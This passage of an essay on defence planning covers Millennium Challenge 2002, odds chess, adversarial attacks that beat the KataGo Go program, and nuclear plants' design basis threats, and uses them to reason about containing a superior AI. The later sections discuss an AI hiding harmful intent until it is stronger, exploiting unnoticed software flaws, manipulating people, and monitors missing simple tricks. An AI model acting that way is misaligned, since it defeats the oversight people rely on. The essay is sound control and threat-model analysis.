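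CSIS points out that the published 2026 strategy doesn't mention Taiwan, and the department doesn't specify what it wants to deter China from doing. Outsiders have less to check than they did in the 1990s. The old reviews averaged 86 pages, while the strategies published since 2018 have averaged 18 and contain hardly any numbers, so nobody could repeat Skelton's arithmetic with the public version of the 2026 strategy.

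The document also discusses a "simultaneity problem", the danger that several enemies act at once. The department still allows for two conflicts, but it expects allies to carry most of the burden in the second. In *Simultaneity*, Mark Montgomery reads this as an admission that the United States can't realistically plan to fight two major wars at the same time.

Earlier American strategies mentioned the Western Hemisphere only in passing, but by December 2025 the confrontation with Venezuela had brought 11,000 more troops to the Caribbean, and the ships there made up about 38 per cent of the US Navy's strength at sea. The Stimson Center notes that the administration has also carried out strikes in Iran, Nigeria, Somalia, Syria and Yemen, against threats that its own strategy ranks low.

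The administration chose much of this, so it isn't only a failure to predict the enemy, but it repeats the pattern of the 1990s, when smaller operations occupied a force built for big wars. Frank Hoffman, who worked on strategy and force planning in the Pentagon, tried to avoid both extremes in *The Next National Defense Strategy* (2025). He criticised proposals to restore the two-war standard, partly because of the national debt, and suggested sizing the forces by a ranked set of missions.

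### The end of JCIDS

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025) reported that on 20 August 2025 Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to close JCIDS. Their main complaint was that it was too slow. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) claimed that the system had once taken 800 days to approve one document, after which "nothing else happened". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* described the order as returning control of requirements to the services after 22 years.

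*Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (Office of the Secretary of War, version dated 7 November 2025) sets out the replacement. The oversight council stops approving the services' documents wherever the law allows. Its main job is now to rank the military's "Key Operational Problems" and the capability gaps behind them each year. The few documents that still need joint approval should get a decision within 15 days, after one round of comments.

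A second group of officials works with industry to analyse the top problems and experiment with possible solutions. A new board, led by the deputy secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then recommends how to spend the Joint Acceleration Reserve, a fund the department planned to start with the 2027 budget.

Much of this is still capabilities-based planning. A short ranked list of operational problems resembles the seven missions that Davis drew from his fifteen wars, and the portfolio reviews that England made official in 2008 continue. The main difference is that the problems now follow from a strategy that names specific enemies.

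The reform could both worsen and ease the obstacle that Fitzsimmons considered most serious. It gives the services more freedom to decide what they need, which could make them even less likely to buy something they don't want, such as the MRAP. But the new board can recommend money for a joint problem, whereas JCIDS could approve a requirement without providing any money to meet it. In exceptional cases, the board can also single out a service's programme for changes or cancellation. The board's influence will depend largely on the size of the reserve, which Feinberg's order left for officials to propose in each budget.

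## The Millennium Challenge exercise of 2002

In the summer after the 2001 review, the Pentagon tested some of Rumsfeld's ideas for transforming the armed forces in Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise against people playing an enemy. US Joint Forces Command ran it from 24 July to 15 August. Congress had ordered the exercise and required it to combine real troops with computer simulation. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) reports that it cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members at 17 simulation sites and nine training areas. The command paid only part of this. According to GAO's *Military Transformation* (2002), it planned to spend about half of its $103 million budget for experiments on the exercise, while the services paid for their own troops.

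The command wanted to know whether American forces could carry out "rapid decisive operations", winning in weeks a war that would once have taken months. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002) sets out the hypothesis that, with a permanent joint headquarters, the American force of 2007 should quickly defeat a determined enemy of the same year. The headquarters would use an "operational net assessment", a study of the enemy as a connected political, economic and military system, to choose actions for their effect on the enemy's behaviour, combining diplomacy and economic pressure with weapons. Like the 2001 review, the hypothesis assumed that planners could anticipate how an enemy would fight.

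The American side, Blue, had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. The enemy side, Red, had 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general who thought the new concepts shallow and too dependent on technology. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, chose Van Riper partly because he was a "devious sort of guy". A control group refereed the exercise. Shortly before the start, Kernan told reporters that the exercise was "free play" and that Red could win.

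Van Riper had reason to doubt this. In a simulation the year before, the referees had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue had never found them. When he complained, the command promised him an honest contest next time.

### The first strike

Van Riper played a rogue general who controlled the south of a country on the Persian Gulf. He described what followed in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), a secret report to the command that the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. Blue moved large forces into the Gulf, then sent an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Red tried twice to open talks, without success. The Bush administration had recently announced that it might attack threatening countries first, so Van Riper saw no advantage in waiting.

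On 26 July he rehearsed the attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, keeping them over land, and Blue did not react. Early the next morning a second group of amphibious ships came through the strait into the Gulf, and Red attacked.

Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept their radios off, while speedboats loaded with explosives attacked the fleet. The salvo overwhelmed the ships' Aegis system, which tracks and shoots down incoming missiles. Zenko counts 19 ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. NOVA's *The Immutable Nature of War*, an interview with Van Riper, gives 16. Van Riper thought the whole attack took "five, maybe ten minutes".

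### Why Blue missed the attack

Blue's analysts had seen signs of the attack. In an intelligence summary from 15 July, they noted that Red's aircraft were practising over water, apparently so that missiles from aircraft and from the surface would reach an important American ship at almost the same moment. The operational net assessment should have turned this into a warning, but Bell's staff didn't expect it.

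Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, could see both sides' plans. In a briefing that September (Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002), he said the assessment had "obviously" failed, and that he had known it was failing before Red struck. Bell had sensed trouble from talking to other commanders, but his staff's analysis did not support him.

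Van Riper assumed that Blue could intercept Red's radio and telephone calls, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier. Red's control towers signalled to aircraft with flashing lights. He told subordinates what he wanted to achieve and left them to work out how, which reduced the number of messages they needed. Blue's planners expected that destroying Red's main communications links would make Red switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could tap. Van Riper notes that Blue's own database described the methods he used.

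*World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002), in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, drew on leaks to describe another deception. Red's boats moved around the American ships until this seemed normal, then attacked on a code word in the broadcast call to prayer.

### How much of the sinking was real

Kernan blamed some of the losses on the simulation. The real ships had to stay in narrow training lanes off the American coast, and the computer moved their simulated counterparts to match. Ships that would normally have stayed beyond the horizon suddenly appeared close to Red's shore. The organisers had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defences because these kept firing at civilian aircraft and shipping.

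Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a post on a naval history blog, argues that these faults leave Van Riper with no basis for claiming victory. It also points out that small boats make poor weapons platforms because they ride roughly at speed and are easy for helicopters to destroy. But the boats may not have mattered much, since Van Riper listed them among the assets that had "minimal effects" and NOVA attributes the sinkings to cruise missiles.

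Van Riper's report includes a partial check on the simulation. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare judged the damage from the recorded hits. He later learned that a modelling fault had stopped some of Blue's missiles from intercepting those fired by aircraft, so he removed every hit from an air-launched missile. Blue still lost all but one of the ships he had originally counted as sunk. His recount makes the result more reliable, but it does not correct for the ships' positions or for the defences that were off against surface-launched missiles.

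The true losses might therefore have been much smaller. But the real Strait of Hormuz is only about 39 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a fleet entering the Gulf can't keep its usual distance from the shore. A real enemy might have been able to exploit the unfair position that the organisers created by accident.

### The restart and the new rules

The sinking threatened the rest of the programme. Paratroopers at Fort Bragg, Marines off San Diego and other troops at Fort Irwin in California were waiting for a landing that required a fleet. Kernan told the referees to refloat it. They ruled that Blue had lost four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, they based this figure on the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue.

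Red had been under some limits from the start, and the referees added more. The table gives the main ones, with the organisers' reasons.

| Limit on Red | Organisers' reason | What Red lost |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks during the 17 days before play began | Blue could not revise its orders in that period | Mines, and missile attacks from merchant ships |
| No major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | Too few staff to run the simulation all day | Most chances to attack at night |
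| No shooting down of an airliner bringing Blue reinforcements | The computer handling the deployment could not stop or change its run | A way to slow Blue's build-up |
| No chemical weapons | Out of character for Red's commander, and unsafe to play around live troops on a tight schedule | Its strongest threat against a landing |
| Air defences exposed, and later switched off if necessary | The live landings had to take place | Its chance to shoot down the landing force |

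The rules for night fighting changed three times in three days. Under the 29 July version, Red's ground forces could not start a fight at night but Blue's could. On the same day, the exercise director began sending orders directly to Red's chief of staff. Van Riper told his team to follow the orders, stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser.

The messages that Van Riper copied into his report show how closely the referees then controlled the war. Red's air-defence crews were to turn on their radars so that Blue could find and bomb them. If Blue failed to destroy the radars, the referees would switch them off. On 5 August Blue's planners found that they lacked the forces to take four disputed islands, so the referees scripted a surrender on two. Blue also couldn't find Red's commander in the simulation, so the referees supplied his location each day until a Blue raid killed him,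 as planned, on 9 August.

### Two accounts of the same exercise

Van Riper concluded that the organisers had scripted the war towards a quick Blue victory and that it could not serve as a test of the concepts. He told NOVA that the exercise started as free play and that the scripting began on about the third or fourth day, after the concepts had fallen short of expectations. When he complained to Kernan during the exercise, Kernan replied that a real enemy would never have done what Van Riper did.

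Kernan defended the exercise by saying that Van Riper saw only Red's side of something much larger. The command had the C-17 transport aircraft for just 36 hours, because the Air Force needed them for operations elsewhere. In a real war, commanders facing chemical weapons would have waited or landed somewhere else, but the exercise had neither the time nor the training areas for that. Much of what Kernan wanted to learn had little to do with who won. One success was a communications system, costing about $500,000, that let Bell plan the landing from an aircraft while in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders.

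These are good reasons for refloating the ships, but not for treating Blue's later victory as evidence that its concepts worked. That is hard to do when the command's own final report, as quoted by Zenko, admits that the referees' limits on Red grew "to the point where the end state was scripted". Yet in its summary, *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, U.S. Joint Forces Command called the exercise its "most extensive and realistic assessment" of the concepts so far. Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, found that the full report rated the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful".

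The evidence about the organisers' motive is weaker. Kernan said that September that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, which he would probably not have said if the organisers had wanted only to confirm their concepts. He held back the operational net assessment and effects-based operations, the two that had done worst against Red. But according to Zenko, other officials emphasised to the press that the exercise had validated all eleven major concepts.

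Gary Anderson, who served on the Red team, later taught the exercise as an example of how not to run a war game, according to *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015). Bell learned more from the exercise. He said Van Riper had done exactly what he should, and he estimated that he had set up at least 20 red teams in later commands.

### What a red team's success and failure establish

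One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, however lucky or gifted the attacker was. But it proves this only about what the red team actually attacked. Red sank a simulated fleet that had some of its defences turned off, which doesn't show that a real fleet would have lost 19 ships. There is much stronger evidence that Blue failed to foresee the attack, because its staff were real people using the real assessment tool, and they had missed the warning before anyone simulated a missile.

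The U.S. Naval Institute's magazine suggested that Red's success might reflect Van Riper's skill as a tactician more than a flaw in the concepts. Even if so, Blue could face an equally skilled enemy in a real war. The magazine likewise said that nobody can guarantee American commanders will always outthink their opponents, and it suggested large conventional forces as insurance against a cleverer one.

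A red team's failure is harder to interpret, because it depends on how likely the team was to find an existing flaw. Suppose a defender thinks there is an even chance that a plan has a serious flaw. If a red team would find such a flaw four times in five, its failure cuts that chance from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. If it would find the flaw only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 47 per cent. If the rules forbid the only attack that would expose the flaw, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

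Even the reassuring figure of 17 per cent covers only the kinds of flaw this team could find. A more skilled opponent may find other kinds, and one with more time or freedom can try things the team had no time to try or was not allowed to do. This is one reason to give red teams advantages that real attackers would lack, as Shah and colleagues propose for testing AI safeguards.

After the restart, Bell's Blue force applied what it had learned and fought off Red's later attacks. Blue may have fixed the weakness, but Red was by then fighting under new rules and soon under a new commander, so the result can't show whether the fix would have held against Van Riper.

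### How rules rebuild a point scenario

At first, Red could choose when to attack, with what and in what order, so the exercise was much more than a point scenario. The referees then took these choices away one at a time. The night rule fixed when Red could fight. The ban on attacking reinforcements guaranteed that Blue's forces would arrive on schedule, although GAO notes that the exercise was supposed to test Blue against an enemy that could obstruct its access to the region. By August the referees were deciding which of Red's troops would surrender and on what day its commander would die.

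The organisers also fixed the enemy's character. Department of Defense officials had built a detailed personality for the rogue general, and Cash said that the weapons Van Riper wanted to use "made no sense" for that personality. The exercise director had given Van Riper a similar reason during the exercise. Van Riper disputed it in his August report, writing that the profile he had worked from clearly included a willingness to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded the mainland. Whoever was right, the organisers were dictating how the adversary would fight, which a test of the hypothesis needed to leave open.

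Most of the rules had a sensible purpose, and they turned the exercise into a script only in combination, because they all protected a timetable that assumed Blue would land. Any effective defence by Red would disrupt that timetable, so the referees had more reason to forbid Red's better ideas.

The usual precedent for overturning a result in a war game is the Japanese navy's exercise before the Battle of Midway in 1942. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the umpires cancelled the loss of several carriers because they did not want to offend the officers who had planned the operation. Japan lost four carriers in the battle. Kernan's referees had a better reason, since thousands of troops were waiting and aircraft were due back, but they too kept planners from learning how their plan could fail.

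Kernan said afterwards that he would prefer to test concepts mostly in simulation, where the organisers can stop, go back and run the same war again without wasting soldiers' time. The command could have let Red and Blue fight several simulated wars to the end, recorded who won, and held the landings separately as training, but Congress had asked for both in a single event.

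## Odds chess and the limits of foreseeing a stronger opponent

Blue's staff had enough evidence to foresee Van Riper's attack, and a more suspicious officer might have done so. More suspicion may not be enough against an opponent that thinks better than any of the defenders, because they may all be unable to work out its plan.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, explains why with the chess argument mentioned earlier. Anyone who could foresee a stronger player's every move could play just as well, but a weaker player can still predict the result. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program so much stronger than any human that its victory is easy to predict even though its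 moves are hard to predict.

A player can predict the result of a game without being able to predict the moves that decide it. Suppose that before each of Stockfish's turns, a club player estimates the probability of each possible move. A second program then picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The player's forecasts for the two programs are the same at every turn, yet the player should expect to lose to Stockfish and beat the random program. Stockfish's surprising moves usually exploit something the player missed, while the random program's are usually blunders.

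*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the argument into a formal proof about superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person. The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can still predict better than chance. For example, a club player can often tell that Stockfish is about to recapture a piece. A guard also may not need to predict a burglar's exact moves if every route to the goods goes through one of two doors.

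The 2001 review assumed that planners could anticipate an adversary's means. Chess players know their opponent's means completely, because both see every piece and know every legal move, yet the weaker player still loses. A defender who knows the attacker's means therefore also needs an advantage that works however the attacker uses them.

### Closed games and unknown rules

How much a defender can foresee also depends on the domain. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem rich if more computing power keeps producing better solutions. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because a search soon finds everything there is to find. Guessing a long random password isn't rich either, because no wrong guess is better than another, so intelligence doesn't help.

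Chess is rich, but people know all its rules. If Stockfish displays the winning line it has calculated, a good player can follow it and usually see why it works. Yudkowsky's stronger claim, which the air conditioner example illustrated earlier, is about domains where the defender doesn't know all the rules. A planner there might see the winning plan in advance and fail to recognise that it would win. Arbital adds that the planner may be unable to put a low limit on how much the other side could achieve.

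Yampolskiy collects arguments for and against this claim. One argument for it is that human psychology is complicated and partly unknown, and the tricks people have already found for exploiting it were often surprising. Another is that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen the limits of what people in the twentieth would do, although their brains were much the same. The main argument against is that people understand some domains very well. For example, chemists can be sure that nobody, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

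Chemists are right that reagents can't turn lead into gold, but physicists have done it in minute amounts with a particle accelerator. An eighteenth-century chemist who concluded that nobody could ever do it would have been wrong, because there was a route that no chemist of the time knew about.

### A handicap instead of a forecast

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. The weaker player still can't foresee their opponent's moves, so the extra material has to make up for that. People can measure how much material offsets a given gap in skill by varying the handicap until the two sides score about equally.

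Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If D is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, the weaker player's expected score is:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. With a rating gap of 400 points, the weaker player should score 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent. A gap of 200 gives about 24 per cent, and 800 gives about 1 per cent. For very large gaps the formula is only a rough guide, because the weaker player scores too rarely to provide much data to check it against.

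In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal applied the formula to an amateur's chances against a computer. With a rating of about 1100, titotal could expect to beat Stockfish 14, rated at an estimated 3549, about once in 1.3 million games.

When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won about nine games in ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. When Stockfish started without a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and 30 more to get a win.

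The winning method was to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. On the usual scale, a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one. A full set comes to 39 points, against 30 for a side without its queen, an advantage of 30 per cent. After all the bishops and knights have been exchanged, the count is 27 to 18, and the advantage grows to 50 per cent.

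Exchanges also leave the stronger side with fewer ways to cause trouble. In the discussion under *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of online odds games, a near-beginner describes beating a program that had started without its bishops and knights. Once the program was down to a rook or so, it had only a few possible moves, and the player could check that each one was safe. The player could not foresee the program's moves at the start, but could use the extra material to simplify the game until they could.

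A rook is worth nearly as much as two bishops on the points scale, but it begins the game shut in a corner. Stockfish had often won back much of the difference before titotal's extra rook could do anything. Davis similarly found that forces already in the region did more to stop the invading army than reinforcements that arrived later.

Players also need skill to use an advantage. titotal quotes the American chess grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to a player near master level but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon blunder a piece anyway.

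### Programs trained to play from behind

titotal's results against Stockfish made a missing queen look like a safe margin even for an amateur. Stockfish, however, looks for the best move against the best possible defence, which is of limited use when it is a queen down and any strong defence would beat it. It doesn't look for the moves most likely to confuse a person.

The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, have trained versions of it to play humans at odds. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difference between playing safely and exploiting an opponent's weaknesses. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited, but also gains nothing from an opponent who always plays rock. The odds versions of Leela take the risk of playing for human weaknesses. They avoid exchanges even when this makes their position objectively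 worse, and they choose unusual pawn arrangements that their opponents are unlikely to have met before.

*Search-contempt* (2025) reports that more search improved earlier odds versions only up to a point, after which they began to play like ordinary programs and got worse at odds chess. A new search method raised the win rate in a queen-odds test from 35 to 58 per cent with the same amount of search, and added about 150 rating points against humans online.

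According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), by December 2025 a person needed to be close to the strength of an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even against Leela at queen odds in blitz. Blitz gives each player only a few minutes, which accounts for some of the difference from titotal's easy wins, but the main lesson for a defender is that the size of a safe margin depends on the opponent used to measure it. A program can become much more dangerous from a losing position without getting any better at ordinary chess.

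*Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports a knight-odds match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) announced a slower match of eight games. Benjamin led 4–3 with one game left, according to a message quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). The latest results, in *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026), come from games in which Leela had no queen and its opponent had no queenside knight.

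The table gives Leela's share of the points in these contests. The times are the human's allowance for the whole game, plus the seconds added for each move. Leela always played quickly.

| Leela's handicap | Human's time | Opponent | Leela's share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 min + 10 s | Aleksandr Lenderman | 83% of 18 games |
| Knight | 60 min + 30 s | Joel Benjamin | 43% of the first 7 games |
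| Rook | 3 min + 2 s (most games) | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 75% of 59 games |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | Players rated 1900 to 2463 | 71% of 31 games |
| Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong | 41% of 34 games |

Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, was the only person to win the queen-for-knight challenge. Several other grandmasters tried and failed. Before the organisers added a second per move, Leela was scoring over 86 per cent against strong players.

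The 90-minute games took place in Jerusalem in November 2025, with prize money for wins and draws so that people would try hard. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The humans had an average rating of 2166. Under the Elo formula, a player with that rating would be expected to score about one point in 2,900 games against a program with Stockfish 14's rating if neither side had a handicap. With an extra rook, the Jerusalem players scored 9 points in 31 games.

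The winners still had to play extremely well. All of them had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent on Lichess, the website where they entered their moves, and some people lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Leela kept the positions so complicated that most players eventually missed something.

The humans did much better with more time. The elite grandmasters with three minutes each scored a smaller share of the points than the much weaker players who had ninety. Leela Chess Zero estimates that the slower games were worth about 600 rating points to the humans at rook odds. Extra time to think may therefore substitute for extra material, and a defender can use it without knowing the opponent's plans.

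Kaufman estimates that in slow games, a fair match against Leela requires a rating of about 2400 for a player with an extra rook and 2600 for a player with an extra knight. He based these estimates on results and did not have to predict any of Leela's moves. But in a fair match the defender loses about as often as the attacker, which is no use to someone trying to contain a dangerous AI.

Even titotal's queen odds would fail about one time in ten. Under the Elo formula, an expected score of 90 per cent requires an advantage of about 380 points, and 99.9 per cent requires about 1,200. A defender who can tolerate only one failure in a thousand would therefore need about 800 more points. That is almost as much as Kaufman estimates an extra knight is worth to a player near master level.

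### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

KataGo, a program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is far better at the board game Go than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat it. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo ran at superhuman settings, but lost to human amateurs.

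The researchers' first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing when doing so could change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

A new attacker, trained against the repaired version of KataGo, found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. More search helped, but the attacker still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

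One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving it nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

These results also show a limit of the Elo formula, which puts every player on a single scale. KataGo beats professionals and the attacker beats KataGo, but amateurs beat the attacker. Ratings that place professionals above amateurs cannot represent all three results. A program's high rating reflects how it does against its usual opponents, and is a poor guide to how it would do against one that has studied its faults.

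KataGo's developers added examples of the ring attack to its training from December 2022. Later versions could defeat the original attacker, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a variant of it that won 56 per cent of games against a version from May 2024, even when that version used a lot of search. They also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final attacker won 42 per cent of games at the same level of search, after using about a quarter as much computing power as the defender.

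The third defence was a Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the usual design was causing the fault. It lost 78 per cent of games to a version of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack, but none of the defences withstood a newly trained attacker. The variants look much alike to people, and it is simple to tell a novice how to stop them.

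A defender could take some comfort from this, because a superhuman attacker may have similar blind spots. But KataGo had been public for about three years before Wang and colleagues found its blind spots. Training their ring attacker took roughly 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it practised against a copy that never changed in response. A defender who has to find the fault during an actual attack would probably have neither the time nor an unchanging opponent to practise against.

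A company that holds the weights of its own AI system could run copies of it to look for faults in advance. But the Go results also suggest that an AI monitor could miss a simple trick even when it is more capable than the system it watches, and the attacker only has to find one.

### How much the games say about real attacks

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting an AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster and argued that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal answers that the same argument would have predicted defeat against Stockfish at queen odds. This example refutes the claim as a general rule, because a large enough advantage in resources will defeat any given level of skill at chess. It doesn't show how large the advantage would have to be in a conflict with an AI.

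Arbital suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI could overcome an enormous material disadvantage. In one of its examples, such an AI might defeat the world's combined armed forces if it had a machine for making proteins and a 72-hour head start. Odds chess can't confirm or refute this, because nobody knows what handicap in chess would be equivalent to the AI's disadvantage.

Chess also leaves out many things that, as titotal accepts, would help the more intelligent side in the real world. Nothing on the board is secret, pieces don't defect, and players can't invent new pieces during a game. On the other hand, humans could start with a far bigger advantage than an extra queen. An AI that people catch early would still depend on them for electricity and computers, and they could cut off both.

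Humans can use that advantage only if they know the contest has begun. An odds player knows this from the first move and can start exchanging pieces immediately. Some of titotal's readers pointed out that an AI that intended harm would have good reason to hide that intention until it was stronger. By then, it might control some of the resources that people had counted as their own.

The count may also be wrong. Both chess players can see all the pieces, but a company can count only the means it knows an AI system has. If the system has found a flaw in the company's software that nobody else has noticed, the company's count leaves it out. In the strong form of Yudkowsky's claim, the company might look at the flaw and still not see how anyone could use it.

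The usual reply is that a superhuman strategy still has to be carried out, which takes access, time and resources, and that physical limits apply to everyone. Davis's delay floor is one such limit, since an army that moves before the defenders can attack will gain ground however good the defenders' weapons are. Limits can also favour the defender. If the warehouse holds twenty tonnes of copper and the only way out is a loading bay that can handle two tonnes an hour, a burglar needs at least ten hours to empty it. The owner can work this out without knowing the burglar's plan, and a guard who checks the bay every hour will catch even a brilliant thief while most of the copper is still inside.

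The calculation is sound as long as the thief has to move the copper. A thief who can forge a bill of sale might take ownership of all twenty tonnes in a minute and let the owner's staff load the lorries over the following week. The guard would see every lorry leave and find the paperwork in order. The limit on the loading bay would still be correct, but the thief would no longer need to get past the guard.

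The reply therefore works best where people understand the domain well and the attacker can't avoid the step they have limited. It is much weaker where the attacker can work through people, whose weaknesses nobody can fully list. A defender can improve the odds by removing routes of attack, much as titotal exchanged pieces, because this leaves fewer moves to foresee. If the owner requires a phone call to a known buyer before any sale, the forger has to deceive two people instead of one. That is harder, but nobody can calculate how much harder in the way the owner calculated the ten hours.

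## Planning containment around the attacker's strength

A defender who can't foresee an attacker's plan can still decide how strong an attacker the defence must withstand. Some safe makers do this by rating a door on how long it resists a person with a given set of tools. The tester may drill, cut or prise wherever the door looks weakest. The rating specifies the attacker's means, as a threat-based planner would, but not who the attacker is or how they will attack.

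American nuclear power plants have followed a standard of this kind since the late 1970s. In 2024 RAND proposed one for AI companies that want to protect their models' weights from theft.

### The design basis threat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, sets a design basis threat, the attack that a plant's owner must be able to defend against. The NRC defines it as a general description of possible adversaries, whom the plant's defences must stop "with high assurance". The main worry is sabotage that would release radioactive material.

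The public text of the rule, eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes attackers with military skills who are willing to kill or be killed and know which equipment to destroy. They may carry silenced automatic weapons and explosives, and arrive by land or water. They may attack as one group through one entrance or as several groups through several entrances. An insider may give them information, or switch off alarms and join the fighting. The rule also covers vehicle bombs, cyber-attacks and a threat from inside the plant.

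The public version doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of the bomb, since these figures could help someone plan an attack. The NRC gives them to the plants in a restricted version.

Each plant chooses how to meet the standard. Of the four sites auditors visited for GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), one relied on detecting intruders far out in open ground, while another stationed guards in bullet-resistant posts at choke points. A fixed scenario would have pushed both towards the same layout.

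The standard used to be much lower. In the 1990s plants had to stop three attackers, helped by one insider who supplied information but didn't fight, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC added a vehicle bomb to the standard after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993. In April 2003, in response to the September 11 attacks, it raised the number of attackers, expanded the list of weapons and enlarged the bomb.

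NRC staff based the new number on the size of known terrorist cells around the world. They reasoned that several cells, like those of September 2001, would not necessarily all attack one plant. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to reconsider the possibility that they would, among others. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the proposed rule that followed included several teams, multiple entry points and a bomb timed to coincide with an assault. The final version added cyber-attacks, according to GAO.

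World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* noted that the updated rule left out attacks from the air, although the September 11 plotters had considered nuclear plants as targets in their original plan. The NRC regards air defence as the government's job, but plants must prepare to limit the damage. A 1967 regulation also excuses plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", a phrase originally written with Cuba in mind.

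### Mock attacks and the guards who counted

The NRC tests plants with mock attacks, usually three over three days. A professional team tries to reach a "target set", the smallest group of equipment whose loss would release radioactive material. The attackers may choose their route, but the standard limits their numbers, weapons, explosives and tactics.

GAO's auditors watched three exercises at one plant, and some or all of the attackers got inside the protected area each time. In two exercises the attackers reached their targets, although it was unclear whether the guards had already "shot" them. In two exercises, once guards had counted as many attackers as the standard specified, they left their outer posts, which covered a hole the attackers had made in the perimeter. In a real attack with one more person than the standard specified, that person could have entered through the unguarded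 hole.

The guards had treated a minimum requirement as a forecast. The plant spent $37 million on improvements in six months and passed a second inspection. The design basis threat leaves the attacker's plan open, but it is still a bounding threat, and people can come to treat its numbers as predictions, just as Pentagon planners came to believe in the warning times of the two wars they planned for.

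The exercises had other limits. Each one ended as soon as the guards stopped the attackers, so a plant with a strong outer defence might never test its inner one. Attackers tended to strike soon after the agreed period began. The NRC had recently approved tests against attackers stronger than the standard, but only at plants that volunteered and had clearly won the first two exercises. GAO concluded that a plant's ability to defend itself was essentially limited to attacks similar to the design basis threat.

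### Who decides how strong the attacker is

The 2003 revision led to a dispute over whether the NRC had set the standard by what terrorists could do or by what plant owners could afford. NRC staff drafted the changes and sent them to the industry for comment. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the owners' trade association, objected to the size of the assumed bomb, several weapons and the insider who turns violent. The staff then reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and removed some of the weapons.

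The institute estimated that defending against a violent insider would cost $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff. Across the 65 sites, that comes to $130 million to $520 million for equipment and $325 million a year for staff. By the institute's count, owners had spent about $1.2 billion on all their security improvements since September 2001.

GAO found that the process created the "appearance" of industry influence. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further and called the influence "inappropriate" in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*.

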